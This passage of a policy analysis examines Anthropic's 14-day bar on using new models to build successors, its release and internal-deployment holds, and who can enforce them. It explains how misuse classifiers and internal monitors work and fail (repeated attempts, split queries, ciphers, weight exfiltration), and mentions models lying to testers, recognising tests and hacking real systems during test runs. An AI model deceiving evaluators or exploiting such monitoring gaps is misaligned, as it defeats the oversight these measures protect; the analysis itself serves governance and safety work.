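The start of the 14 days is just as uncertain, because "after training" might mean after pretraining or after all the later stages as well. If the 14 days began when pretraining ended and the later stages took a month, the bar would expire before the model was finished. If they began only once the model was finished, staff might use an earlier version for research before the bar took effect.

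These gaps are avoidable. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a LessWrong post from 11 November, sets out the choices involved in designing such a rule. The waiting period can start from the first checkpoint (a saved version of the model), the final one, or any that is similar enough to the version the company ends up using. annawang prefers a rule that applies to every checkpoint in a covered family of models and allows only safety testing until a fixed number of days after the developer registers that checkpoint with an auditor. Anthropic's rule bars much less, since staff may use a new model for anything except capabilities research.

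### Two weeks with a new model

Suppose Anthropic finishes training its most capable model yet on 1 March (day 0). Safety researchers start testing the new model, while the teams working on its successor keep using the previous model.

On day 5, a tester runs the new model in a simulated office and catches it lying about its work. On day 9, an engineer wants the new model's advice on which data to use in the next pretraining run, but has to ask the older model instead. On 15 March, day 14, the engineer can ask the new model. The bar ends that day regardless of what the tester found, so if the lying is serious, someone at Anthropic has to decide separately to keep the model away from research.

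Anthropic has not published a list of permitted tasks, so the categories below are based on Amodei's wording and on Parekh's report that staff may use the model for safety and security work during the wait.

| Task during the 14 days | Status | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the new model for deception or dangerous abilities | Allowed | This is safety work |
| Using it to find security flaws in Anthropic's systems | Allowed | This is security work |
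| Using it to answer customers' questions | Allowed | This is not Anthropic's research, though a customer could be another AI company |
| Using it to design the successor's training run | Barred | The aim is a more capable model |
| Using it to invent a more efficient training method | Barred | The aim is the same, even if the team tries the method on small models first |
| Using it to write data filters | Unclear | Removing instructions for making weapons serves safety, while removing badly written text makes the successor more capable |
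| Using it to produce training data, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems | Unclear, probably barred | The aim is a more capable model, but producing data in bulk may not count as "research" |
| Using it to maintain software that all research teams share | Unclear | The work helps safety and capabilities research alike |
| Training the new model further | Unclear | An improved version might count as a "future" model or as the same one |

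The unclear tasks make up much of the work AI models do inside an AI company. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), a summary of SiliconANGLE's coverage, reported that Anthropic was using its unreleased Model 2 heavily last summer for work such as writing software and automating engineering. If Anthropic treats most of that work as general engineering, a new model could start doing it on day 0, and the bar would affect only a small group of researchers. The bar would affect much of the company if Anthropic applies it to any software that ends up helping a training run.

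Data filters are a good test because Amodei gave code for filtering data as an example of the "mundane and unremarkable" ways AI companies have long used their models. He may therefore not have meant to bar this use. But better data makes better models, and the rule has no exception for mundane work.

The rule depends on the purpose of the research, which is hard to check from outside. The same experiment can help a safety team understand a model and help another team improve it. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest where to draw the line between capabilities research and other research. They also want each company to log its computing work, and they explain how the logs could be used to verify a waiting period. With such logs, an auditor could at least see whether anyone had used the new model for capabilities work before day 14.

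Even full compliance would delay Anthropic's research by less than two weeks, because researchers can keep using the older model and prepare experiments for the new model to start on day 14.

### Recursive self-improvement as a spectrum

Amodei chose a waiting period because he sees recursive self-improvement as a spectrum, which he described in a passage that both Häggström and Lifland quote. At one end are uses of AI that Anthropic and other companies have had for years, such as making the calculations on their chips more efficient. At the other end is what he called "full RSI", in which a model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding, and the successor does the same. He wrote that AI cannot do this yet but may be able to in the near future, and that it would be dangerous for any company to try. Four days later, Kaplan wrote that because the company is uncertain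 about alignment, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

Amodei wants "a principled way to draw a line" somewhere between the two ends of the spectrum. A ban on particular activities would require someone to judge how much of each project the AI was doing by itself. A waiting period avoids that judgment because it limits when a company can use a model for this work, not how much of the work the model may do. That is also its main weakness, because on day 15 Anthropic could give the new model the entire design of its successor, the far end of the spectrum, and still be following the rule.

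A wait can limit how fast the cycle repeats. If training took no time and each model had to wait 14 days before working on the next, a company could still go through 26 generations in a year. A 60-day wait would allow six and a 90-day wait four. Training a frontier model takes long enough that none of these limits would hold a company back today. They would matter if AI made the rest of the process very fast, which is the situation Amodei is worried about.

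He claimed only that a short delay prevents the "tightest version of the RSI loop", in which a new model starts improving the next one immediately, and gives people more time to study each model. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, thought 14 days, though not long, would effectively limit the "recursive" part of recursive self-improvement. A two-week wait prevents an immediate start almost by definition. Whether it makes the process safer depends on what people can learn about a model in that time and whether they act on it.

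### The 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law

Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, one of which is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He suggested starting with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could increase "substantially". The proposed legal limit differs from Anthropic's 14-day bar in length and in other ways.

It would cover a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", whereas Anthropic's rule covers any model that advances the frontier, even slightly. A company could exploit the word "significantly" by improving its models in small steps. Ten gains of 5% compound to about 63%, but no single gain looks significant. The proposal by annawang deals with this by comparing each new version with the last model that completed its wait, so small gains eventually trigger a new waiting period.

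The legal version would prohibit more uses. A company could not use the model "to enhance the capabilities" of future frontier models, whether or not the work counted as research. The legal wait would therefore clearly cover producing training data for a successor, but it is uncertain whether Anthropic's rule does.

Anthropic could adopt a 60-day bar now. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, criticizes Amodei because he won't do so without a guarantee that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. Häggström argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, unconditionally. Amodei would presumably answer that a careful company can do little good after falling behind. That answer is somewhat persuasive against a 60-day wait, because Anthropic's researchers would always be working with a model at least two months old in a very close race. But it isn't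 a reason to choose 14 days over 20 or 30.

### A clock compared with the policy's thresholds

Under the three-way test, the bar is outside the policy because version 3.4 doesn't require it and Anthropic hasn't written it into the text.

The AI research threshold is the part of the policy closest to the 14-day bar, since both address the same danger. But the threshold depends on a finding about how fast AI is improving, while the bar starts automatically when Anthropic finishes training a frontier model. The bar would last 14 days whether the new model sped up research only a little or could replace every researcher at the company.

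The bar also doesn't depend on safeguards. For automated research, the policy recommends that developers be able to make a strong argument that risk is contained, and a company following that recommendation would hold a model back until it could make the argument. The bar lifts on day 14 whether or not Anthropic has such an argument, and having one earlier doesn't shorten the wait.

The bar can also end before the policy requires Anthropic to publish a risk analysis. Suppose that on day 2, with staff already using the new model for security work, Anthropic determines that the model poses a significantly greater risk from automated research than earlier models. The policy gives the company 30 days, until day 32, to publish an analysis. The bar ends on day 14, so Anthropic could use the model to build its successor for 18 days before the public read about the risk.

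Anthropic could give the bar some weight under the policy, without amending the policy, by describing the bar as a safeguard in the next Risk Report. The company could still drop the bar after that, but it would have to do so publicly.

### The review before internal deployment

Before it announced the bar, Anthropic had already described a "pre-internal-deployment review process" for new models, in the chapter on misaligned models in its August Risk Report. A review at this point concerns whether the company's own staff and systems should start using a model at all. The bar covers only the use of a model to build its successor, and it applies even if a review finds nothing wrong.

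The two could therefore operate one after the other. If a review took three days, staff could start using the model for most work on day 3 and for capabilities research on day 14. If the review took 20 days, the bar would have no effect because it would end before the model was available.

It is unclear whether the review already imposed a minimum wait. Any review that must finish before deployment causes some delay, but not necessarily a fixed one. Amodei said Anthropic "will adopt" the 14-day wait and described it as a "first small step", which suggests that the company had no comparable fixed wait before. The retired alignment goal also suggests this, because it made an exception for temporary use before an audit.

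Nobody can hurry a fixed wait, which gives it one advantage over a review. Reviewers who know that hundreds of colleagues are waiting for a better model may be tempted to finish early, and a 14-day minimum removes the reward for doing so. But only a review can end in a refusal. Anthropic would get more from the bar if it treated the 14 days as a minimum and also required the reviewers' approval on day 14.

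Extra days are also only as useful as the tests run in them. Among the limitations of its August assessment, Anthropic listed that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow. Another week of testing won't reveal much about a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test. According to the LessWrong proposal, some faults appear only when many copies of a model work together, or when a model works on long tasks or remembers earlier ones, and are harder to find in a short period. That is a good reason to lengthen the wait as models improve.

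### How much time the bar could gain

The day after the essay appeared, Lifland used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to publish estimates of how much various waiting periods would slow AI progress. Takeoff is the period in which AI takes over more and more AI research and progress speeds up. The estimates use two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher matches the best humans at AI research, so it can fully automate the field. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI can automate nearly all white-collar work.

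| Waiting period | Median delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Median delay to a Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

On these figures, each day of waiting postpones the first milestone by roughly a day and the second by nearly two. The second delay is probably longer because AI does all the research after the first milestone, so using an out-of-date model slows progress more.

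Both figures for the 14-day wait are well above the two to three days that Lifland estimated for the pretraining delay. The 14-day wait could gain more time despite being shorter because it would apply to every new model, while the pretraining delay happens only once.

Häggström made a much simpler estimate. He supposed that after six more generations of Claude, Anthropic could no longer stop its AI from taking control, and multiplied six by the 14-day wait to get 84 days of waiting. He called his assumptions optimistic because they include no progress during each wait and no stock of unused ideas to use afterwards. He also thinks six generations may be far too many.

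The estimated delay depends heavily on how much progress the old model allows during the wait. If a new model makes research twice as fast as the old one did, the old model needs 14 days for work that the new one could do in seven, so the wait delays progress by seven days. If the new model makes research only one and a half times as fast, the delay is about 4.7 days per generation, or 28 days over six generations. That equals Lifland's four weeks for the second milestone, but the match is partly luck, since the AI Futures model works differently and the two estimates have different end points. Still, Häggström's 84 days and Lifland's four weeks need not conflict, because research that continues during the wait could account for much of the gap.

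The bar therefore also slows Anthropic's research most when a new model is much more capable than the last one. According to SC Media, Anthropic described Model 2 as a "noticeable improvement" but a smaller leap than Mythos Preview. Two weeks without Mythos Preview would probably have slowed the company's research more than two weeks without Model 2.

Lifland's estimates depend on several assumptions that may not hold:

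- **The wait lasts.** The 14-day figures assume that Anthropic keeps the rule throughout takeoff, but for now it is an experiment. If the company dropped the rule after one model, it would gain at most 14 days and probably much less.
- **Every improvement has to wait.** Lifland called this assumption generous for the 60 to 90 day period. Suppose Anthropic produced a slightly better version of a model every week but counted only one version in each quarter as advancing the frontier. Its researchers could use all the others immediately, and the delay would shrink.
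- **The law arrives early.** The 60 to 90 day estimate has the wait starting in January 2027. Amodei only outlined the legislation on 30 November, so a legal wait would almost certainly start later and might miss part of the takeoff.
- **The model is roughly right.** Lifland stressed that the figures for the longer wait are highly uncertain medians from wide distributions. The difference between two weeks and two months is probably more reliable than either number.

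The bar's effect also depends on Anthropic's position relative to its competitors. If OpenAI built a Superhuman AI Researcher first and had no waiting period, Anthropic's bar would not delay that milestone, although it would still give Anthropic's staff two weeks to examine each of their models. A legally required wait would avoid this problem among American companies. Lifland thinks that 60 to 90 days would be far too short to provide the slowdown needed, and recommends a longer period. He still welcomed the 14-day experiment, partly because it lets a company practice the technique before more depends on it.

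## Testing the holds on general release and internal use

In both cases, Anthropic held a model back while it improved the safeguards around it. This resembles how the Responsible Scaling Policy originally worked, so the two holds are closer to the policy than the pretraining delay or the 14-day bar. But the public evidence doesn't show that version 3.4 required either hold. Whether it required the hold on general release depends on what kind of misuse the classifiers were failing to stop, which Amodei did not specify.

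### Which launches Anthropic pushed back

Amodei wrote that the pause was "pushing back some model launches", but the passage Johnson quotes includes no model names or start date. Eadicicco reported on 30 November that the pause was under way. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public.

The pause may have ended before that release, and Fable 5.2 may have been one of the delayed models. METR tested an early version of the underlying model in September, which left time for a delay, although ordinary testing also takes time. But Amodei wrote on 30 November that the pause would last "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", which suggests that the work was unfinished. More likely, the pause began after the release on 9 November or covers only models stronger than Fable 5.2. A pause that began after the release was at most 21 days old when Amodei announced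 it, but one that covers only stronger models could have started much earlier.

Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), says the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, and anyone can use it. Organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic could therefore pause general release and still give a new model to vetted customers, since weak classifiers are mainly a problem for the Fable version.

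This arrangement has a basis in the policy, since Anthropic lists "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards" among its ASL-3 protections. The company had also held back a model in this way before. According to ai.rud.is, it delayed Mythos 5 because of the model's hacking ability until the safeguards for Fable 5 were ready.

### How a misuse classifier works

A misuse classifier examines a conversation and estimates whether the user is trying to do something harmful. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* (2025) describes Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers" as additional AI systems that scan messages between users and Claude. They are one layer of a "defense in depth", overlapping safeguards that may each be imperfect but together should stop most threats.

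Developers can build classifiers in several ways, including three listed in the *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. They can give a general language model written instructions for judging conversations, and these instructions are easy to change. They can train a separate model on examples of harmful and harmless requests. They can also use a linear probe, a simple formula that checks the main model's internal activity for signs of harm. A probe needs little extra computation because the main model has already done most of the calculation.

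A classifier typically produces a score, and the developer chooses the score at which the system blocks a request or cuts off an answer. Suppose users seek help with a weapon in 100 out of a million conversations. A classifier that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will block 95 harmful conversations and miss five. It will also block about 1,000 harmless ones, many of them probably from scientists. If the developer lowers the cutoff to catch some of the five it missed, the classifier will also block more harmless conversations.

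Average error rates can make a classifier look safer than it is, because attackers can try again. If each disguised request has a 1% chance of getting through, and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Developers therefore also ask skilled testers to attack their classifiers, and measure how long the testers take to find a jailbreak, how much dangerous information they get, and whether the same jailbreak works on other questions.

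How strong a classifier needs to be also depends on the model it is used with. Five missed conversations may do little harm if the model provides no more than a textbook would, but a great deal if it can replace an expert. The shortfall Amodei described may therefore have come from the models becoming more dangerous, even if the classifiers were as good as ever.

Even a strong classifier gives no protection when it is off, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic did not notice for most of that time. ai.rud.is notes that the company later raised its earlier risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". The gap involved contractors and had closed months before the essay, so it probably isn't the shortfall behind the pause.

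A classifier that sees one conversation at a time can also miss someone who splits a dangerous project into many innocent-looking questions. To catch that, a company needs searchable records. Anthropic does not keep many customers' data, and acknowledges that extending this to everyone would "greatly hamper" its efforts to detect misuse. In May, it said it was working on better retention practices for "certain future models". As Amodei described it, the release pause depends only on the classifiers.

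### What the automated attacks revealed

Anthropic's work on the Roadmap's red-teaming goal, which it completed on 6 October, is the best public evidence about how it tests its classifiers. The company compared its automated attacks with the best entries in bug bounties it had run between 20 April and 11 September. The 24 comparisons covered eight questions and three generations of biological weapons classifiers. The automated system won 23 and tied one.

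This result shows that Anthropic has a strong attacker, but not how strong the classifiers are. Anthropic published the number of wins but not how much dangerous information the attacks obtained. A win could mean a complete set of instructions or one more useful detail than the best human got. The 24 results come from only eight questions, so they are weaker evidence about a new question than 24 independent results would be. The comparison did not include chemical weapons or hacking.

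The attacks may have led to the pause. From October, Anthropic could find weaknesses in two days that had taken outsiders weeks or months, and in November Amodei wrote that the company had found its classifiers inadequate. The order of events fits, but Anthropic has not publicly linked the attacks to the pause. If the attacks did expose the problem, the Roadmap goal would have helped to stop several releases, though it did not itself restrict any.

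### Whether the policy required the release pause

The answer depends on what was wrong with the classifiers:

| Possible shortfall | What version 3.4 provides | Status of the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker than the first Constitutional Classifiers against known chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic's plan sets those classifiers as the minimum | Implements the policy |
| Too narrow for a model that can help create novel weapons | The plan calls for protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across a wider range of uses | Implements the policy |
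| Above the minimum, but below a higher standard that Anthropic has since chosen | No requirement to meet the higher standard | Outside the policy |
| Too weak against hacking | No threshold or minimum for hacking | Outside the policy |

A classifier could fall below the minimum for known weapons even if nobody changed it. If a new model could write fluently in a cipher that the classifier can't decode, users could get answers that the classifier would have blocked on an older model. Anthropic would have to improve the classifier to keep its protection as robust as before, and pausing releases would be a natural way to make time for that.

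The wider range of uses is another plausible trigger. If testing showed that an unreleased model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon, classifiers built mainly for known weapons might miss the relevant questions. Anthropic has not announced that any of the paused models crossed that threshold.

Amodei's wording better fits a standard higher than the policy's minimum. He referred to what "we believe more capable models require" and did not mention a threshold, the ASL-3 protections or that minimum. On that evidence, the pause is outside the policy.

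The improved classifiers could still become part of the policy. Anthropic writes there that it "will maintain equally or more robust measures over time" and publish updates in its Risk Reports. "Equally" can be read in two ways. If it refers to the latest protections, each improvement for biological or chemical weapons raises the minimum, and the better classifiers would extend the policy even though the pause did not. If it refers to the original ASL-3 protections, Anthropic could later go back to weaker classifiers.

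### If the concern was hacking

The risk of hacking may well have been one reason for the holds. Johnson attributed them to the danger that the model would help bad actors or take unauthorized actions "such as hacking", although Amodei did not say this in the passage Johnson quotes. Near the start of his essay, Amodei gave both cyberattacks and biological weapons as examples of misuse that safeguards should prevent. The closest precedent, Anthropic's earlier delay of Mythos 5, concerned hacking. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was also slowing the release of a model, Astra, because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities.

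A pause for that reason would address a danger the policy mostly leaves to other documents. Anthropic writes that its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts cover risks other than catastrophic ones. A cyberattack that destabilized global systems could count as catastrophic under the policy, but none of the thresholds covers hacking. In his review of the August report, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz called it "odd, even now" to leave hacking out of the main threats. He understood the argument that hacking alone isn't catastrophic enough, but thought Anthropic had to deal with it in practice.

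On 10 November, Anthropic declared the automated research threshold met. The policy's recommendation to the industry for that threshold does cover catastrophic cyberattacks, because it concerns catastrophic harm by any user and isn't limited to particular weapons. If Anthropic paused its releases to move toward this standard, it was following advice that it gave the industry but has not itself committed to follow.

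### The delayed internal deployment

A model held back from the public could still cause harm inside Anthropic, so the company also relies on monitoring and controls. In its August report, Anthropic divided these into asynchronous monitoring, in which automated systems search records of what models have done, and blocking interventions, which can stop an action before it causes harm. The blocking measures include isolated environments, reviews of code changes, security for model weights, and classifiers that watch internal use.

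The difference matters most for harm that the company can't undo. If a model copies its own weights to an outside computer, a search of the records the next day may reveal the theft but won't recover the weights, so a blocking control has to work the first time.

The summer's incidents showed how hard it is to find rare misbehavior afterwards. Mowshowitz points out that models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and Anthropic did not notice until events at OpenAI prompted a large review. Three of those runs, about one in 47,000, led to the hacking of real systems. A company that checked a random 1% of the runs would have only about a 3% chance of seeing any of the three.

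Anthropic has since strengthened both kinds of protection. On 31 August, it reported that it had extended its monitoring of records to most internal use of frontier models as agents, and that it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. By October, it was adding digital signatures to all its internal model traffic, as part of a project to verify which model weights produced an answer. The signatures had already revealed one rare, harmless fault. These may be some of the improvements for which Anthropic delayed the model's full use, but Amodei did not list any.

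### Whether the delayed model was Model 2

Anthropic was already using Model 2, an unreleased model, heavily last summer, both to write software and to generate data. This shows how much the company can rely on a model it never releases. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, and told Axios that it routinely trains "many different exploratory versions" it doesn't intend to release. Model 2 is therefore unlikely to be one of the models whose launch Anthropic pushed back.

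It could be the model whose internal use Anthropic delayed, but only if the delay came before the heavy use, because a company can't limit a model's use while relying on it throughout its engineering work. If the delay came after the August report, it more likely involved a newer model. Amodei gave no date for the delay, so both are possible.

Model 2 also shows why a company might restrict internal use of a model whose general abilities look ordinary, since such a model could still have a large effect on the company's AI research. Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 scored only 1.5 points higher on Anthropic's general capability index than Mythos 5, which is already on sale. He equates that gap to about a month of progress. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. He guesses that Anthropic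 built Model 2 for internal work and did not give it many general skills.

Outsiders have checked the company's account of these risks to a limited extent. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and called their work "relatively lightweight". They relied entirely on the internal version of the August report, so their review can't show whether the monitoring works as the report describes. Anthropic could veto publication or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

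### Whether the policy required the internal delay

Version 3.4 does not require Anthropic to delay internal use until monitoring improves. In its own plan for sabotage by misaligned models, Anthropic commits only to reporting, but it recommends that companies in the industry restrict and monitor their internal use of AI. Amodei's description of the delay closely matches those recommendations, so Anthropic did more than its own plan required.

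Anthropic's August report described a review before internal deployment. If the reviewers or the Responsible Scaling Officer found the monitoring inadequate and refused full deployment, the delay would have resulted from the policy's procedures. Amodei did not mention a review or a refusal, so on present evidence the delay is outside the policy. A dated record of the decision could change that conclusion.

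An earlier version of the policy contained a rule much closer to both holds. According to the current policy's changelog, from October 2024 Anthropic's ASL-3 standard required systems open to the public to pass intensive red-teaming, while internal use required access controls and monitoring instead. In 2026, Anthropic similarly wanted stronger classifiers before general release, and limited use and better monitoring before full internal deployment.

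### How close the holds come to the policy's original method

Amodei wants a law that would apply this method to every frontier developer. The Associated Press quotes his proposal to block models that reach certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". The release pause is a voluntary version of that idea, because Anthropic compared its classifiers with its models' abilities and decided to wait for better classifiers. The internal delay followed similar reasoning. The 14-day bar, by contrast, ends on a fixed day regardless of the safeguards, and Anthropic could not have measured the abilities of a model it had not begun to pretrain.

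A rule like this works best if a company publishes in advance which ability it considers dangerous and which safeguard it requires. Anthropic has published neither for these holds. When it resumes general releases, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the classifiers met the original standard or the company lowered it. To judge that, they would need to know what kind of misuse worried Anthropic, how the classifiers performed against attacks before and after the pause, and what result the company considered good enough.

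The next Risk Report may not provide this information. It has to cover an unreleased model only if that model significantly raises the risk of sabotage or automated research, so Anthropic could leave out a model whose only problem is weak misuse classifiers. The report is more likely to cover the internal delay, because it must review decisions to start using riskier models internally.

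## Who can hold Anthropic to the measures

The chief executive's announcement of the November measures does not by itself give any outsider the power to force Anthropic to keep them. The board could order him to keep them, but it has no duty to. Anthropic can drop a measure, but it risks legal liability if it then tells the public that the measure is still in force.

Two hypothetical cases help test each overseer's powers. In the first, Anthropic starts pretraining on 11 January even though its security team has told Amodei that the new protections for the model's weights are unfinished. In the second, Anthropic finishes a frontier model in March, and a research team uses the model to design its successor's training run on day 5 of the 14-day bar.

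Whether the January start would break a promise is debatable. Amodei's condition was that Anthropic be satisfied with its progress, so he could read the security team's warning and still declare himself satisfied. The day-5 experiment plainly violated the ban, unless he had already lifted it.

### Inside Anthropic

The Responsible Scaling Officer could block the January run by refusing to approve it. Under Anthropic's policy, the officer approves relevant development decisions "based on our risk assessments". Amodei's essay neither created nor extended this power. If the risk assessment supports the run, the policy gives the officer no reason to refuse merely because the company missed an aim Amodei set outside the policy. In the day-5 case, the officer may have nothing to approve, since a team's choice of model for one experiment may not count as a relevant decision.

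A colleague who saw the experiment could report it, anonymously if they preferred, through the company's channel for suspected breaches of the policy. Staff can choose from at least two recipients, including the officer and an executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic must investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms, document its findings and protect the person who reported it from retaliation. It must promptly tell the board about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, and it may also tell the public.

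But the channel is for "potential noncompliance with this policy", and the policy contains no 14-day bar. The officer, who also interprets the policy, could correctly close the case the day it arrived. The board would still get a quarterly update that includes unsubstantiated reports, so the directors might hear about the experiment up to three months later, long after the 14 days had ended.

A complaint about the January run would have a better chance if it concerned something the policy covers. For example, the last Risk Report might have described a security control that the new training cluster lacks. Anthropic must follow its description or report the change, so it would breach the policy if it started the run without the control and concealed this. Anthropic also commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but that review covers the policy's main procedures, and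 the reviewers would have no reason to test a rule from an essay.

Apart from its powers under the policy, the board can give the chief executive instructions on any subject and can dismiss him, so it could order him to wait. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors and would probably learn of the January run from the company's briefings. The trustees could not stop the run themselves, but they could press the directors to act, ask for an outside review of the next Risk Report, or eventually choose different directors. These steps might come in time to affect a long pretraining run, but probably not a 14-day wait.

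Staff could also speak publicly. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns, but confidentiality duties might limit what they could prove.

### Evaluators with employee-like access

Amodei proposes to address the problem of trust by letting outsiders watch. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments" and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive access as embedded evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace.

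Embedded evaluators would probably notice the January run. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they can observe models during training, follow the decisions behind them and speak directly to employees. They could ask the security team whether its work was finished. The day-5 experiment would be easier to miss among thousands of other uses of the company's models. To find it, evaluators would need logs showing who had used the new model and why. Anthropic concedes that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should be able to see.

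The independent evaluators' main power is to publish. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. This gives METR a stronger position than it had when it reviewed the August report's section on misaligned models, because Anthropic could have blocked that review. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes. If METR has the same right to disclose redactions as in its November review, it could say publicly that it had found a problem even if it had to leave out the details.

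Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Its record suggests that these ties do not stop it from criticizing Anthropic, since it publicly criticized the company's "less than two" wording in November. When METR reviewed the February Risk Report, it published its original review alongside the updated one, so readers could still see its first criticisms after Anthropic agreed to changes.

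Gyges' point about authority is harder to answer. A bank can't tell its supervisors to leave, because the law gives them the right to be there, but METR is at Anthropic by invitation. The concern about Accenture is different. It and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, which gives Accenture a reason to avoid a public quarrel with Anthropic.

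Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that it is too early to talk about verifying such commitments. Companies rarely make structured safety claims that an outsider could prove false, and researchers haven't settled on a way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. This is a serious problem for the January run, because an evaluator can't verify that alignment has reached a "higher standard" without knowing the standard. The 14-day bar would be easier to check if Anthropic defined the bar's terms, because an evaluator could then give a yes-or-no answer.

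### What California can enforce

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations, according to Morrison Foerster. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of Anthropic's size.

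Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". The framework covers some matters that the policy's thresholds omit, including cyberattacks, and describes how the company protects model weights. If Anthropic started the January run with weaker protection than the framework describes, it could be breaking state law, whatever Amodei had written. But his "higher standard" may be well above what the framework describes, and Anthropic could fall short of that standard without breaking the law. He also wrote that the company hopes to formalize its new measures, which suggests that it had not yet added them to any binding document.

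SB 53 also bars a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. The ban extends beyond the framework and could apply to an essay, although the law exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

The difference matters most for the 14-day bar. In the first three rows below, the bar exists only in the essay.

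| What Anthropic does | Duty to comply with its framework | Ban on false or misleading statements |
|---|---|---|
| Announces the end of the bar, then uses a new model on day 5 | No breach | No breach |
| Uses the model on day 5 while telling the public that it waits 14 days | No breach | Probable breach |
| Announces a bar that it never intends to follow | No breach | Probable breach |
| Adds the bar to its framework, then uses the model on day 5 | Breach | Breach if it also claims to have complied |

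The attorney general would first have to learn of a breach. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists what companies must send to the state's Office of Emergency Services: assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of critical safety incidents. Neither starting a training run early nor using a model on day 5 is in itself a critical safety incident, so the state would more likely hear about it from METR or an employee.

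The law might not protect that employee. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) explains that late amendments narrowed the group of workers it covers. The final text protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester would probably qualify, but an engineer on the team that ran the day-5 experiment might not.

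California deliberately designed the law this way. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a system in which companies are trusted to design their own safety practices and government bodies can check their claims. It concludes that California still has to respond to the challenges of recursive self-improvement, the danger that the 14-day bar addresses. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

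### The EU AI Act and the White House Accord

European regulators have stronger sanctions. Under the EU AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

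The Commission might know about the January run in advance. A provider must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a set amount of training computation, and Anthropic's next frontier model almost certainly will. But the notification concerns the model's size. To object to the run, the Commission would need to show that Anthropic had failed to manage a systemic risk under the Act, and it would not be enough that Amodei had hoped for better security.

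The Act is harder for the Commission to apply to the day-5 experiment, because it excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A frontier model would usually be unreleased in its first 14 days, and designing a training run is research. The Commission would have a better case if Anthropic had already started selling access to the model.

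The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Its signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, which is before the January run could start.

OpenAI's response shows that a company may be able to satisfy the Accord while giving assessors limited access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors and presented the program as meeting its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, found this claim plausible but thought the program fell short of chief executive Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators employee-level access. An auditor with similarly limited access to Anthropic would probably not discover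 the day-5 experiment.

### What investors could sue over

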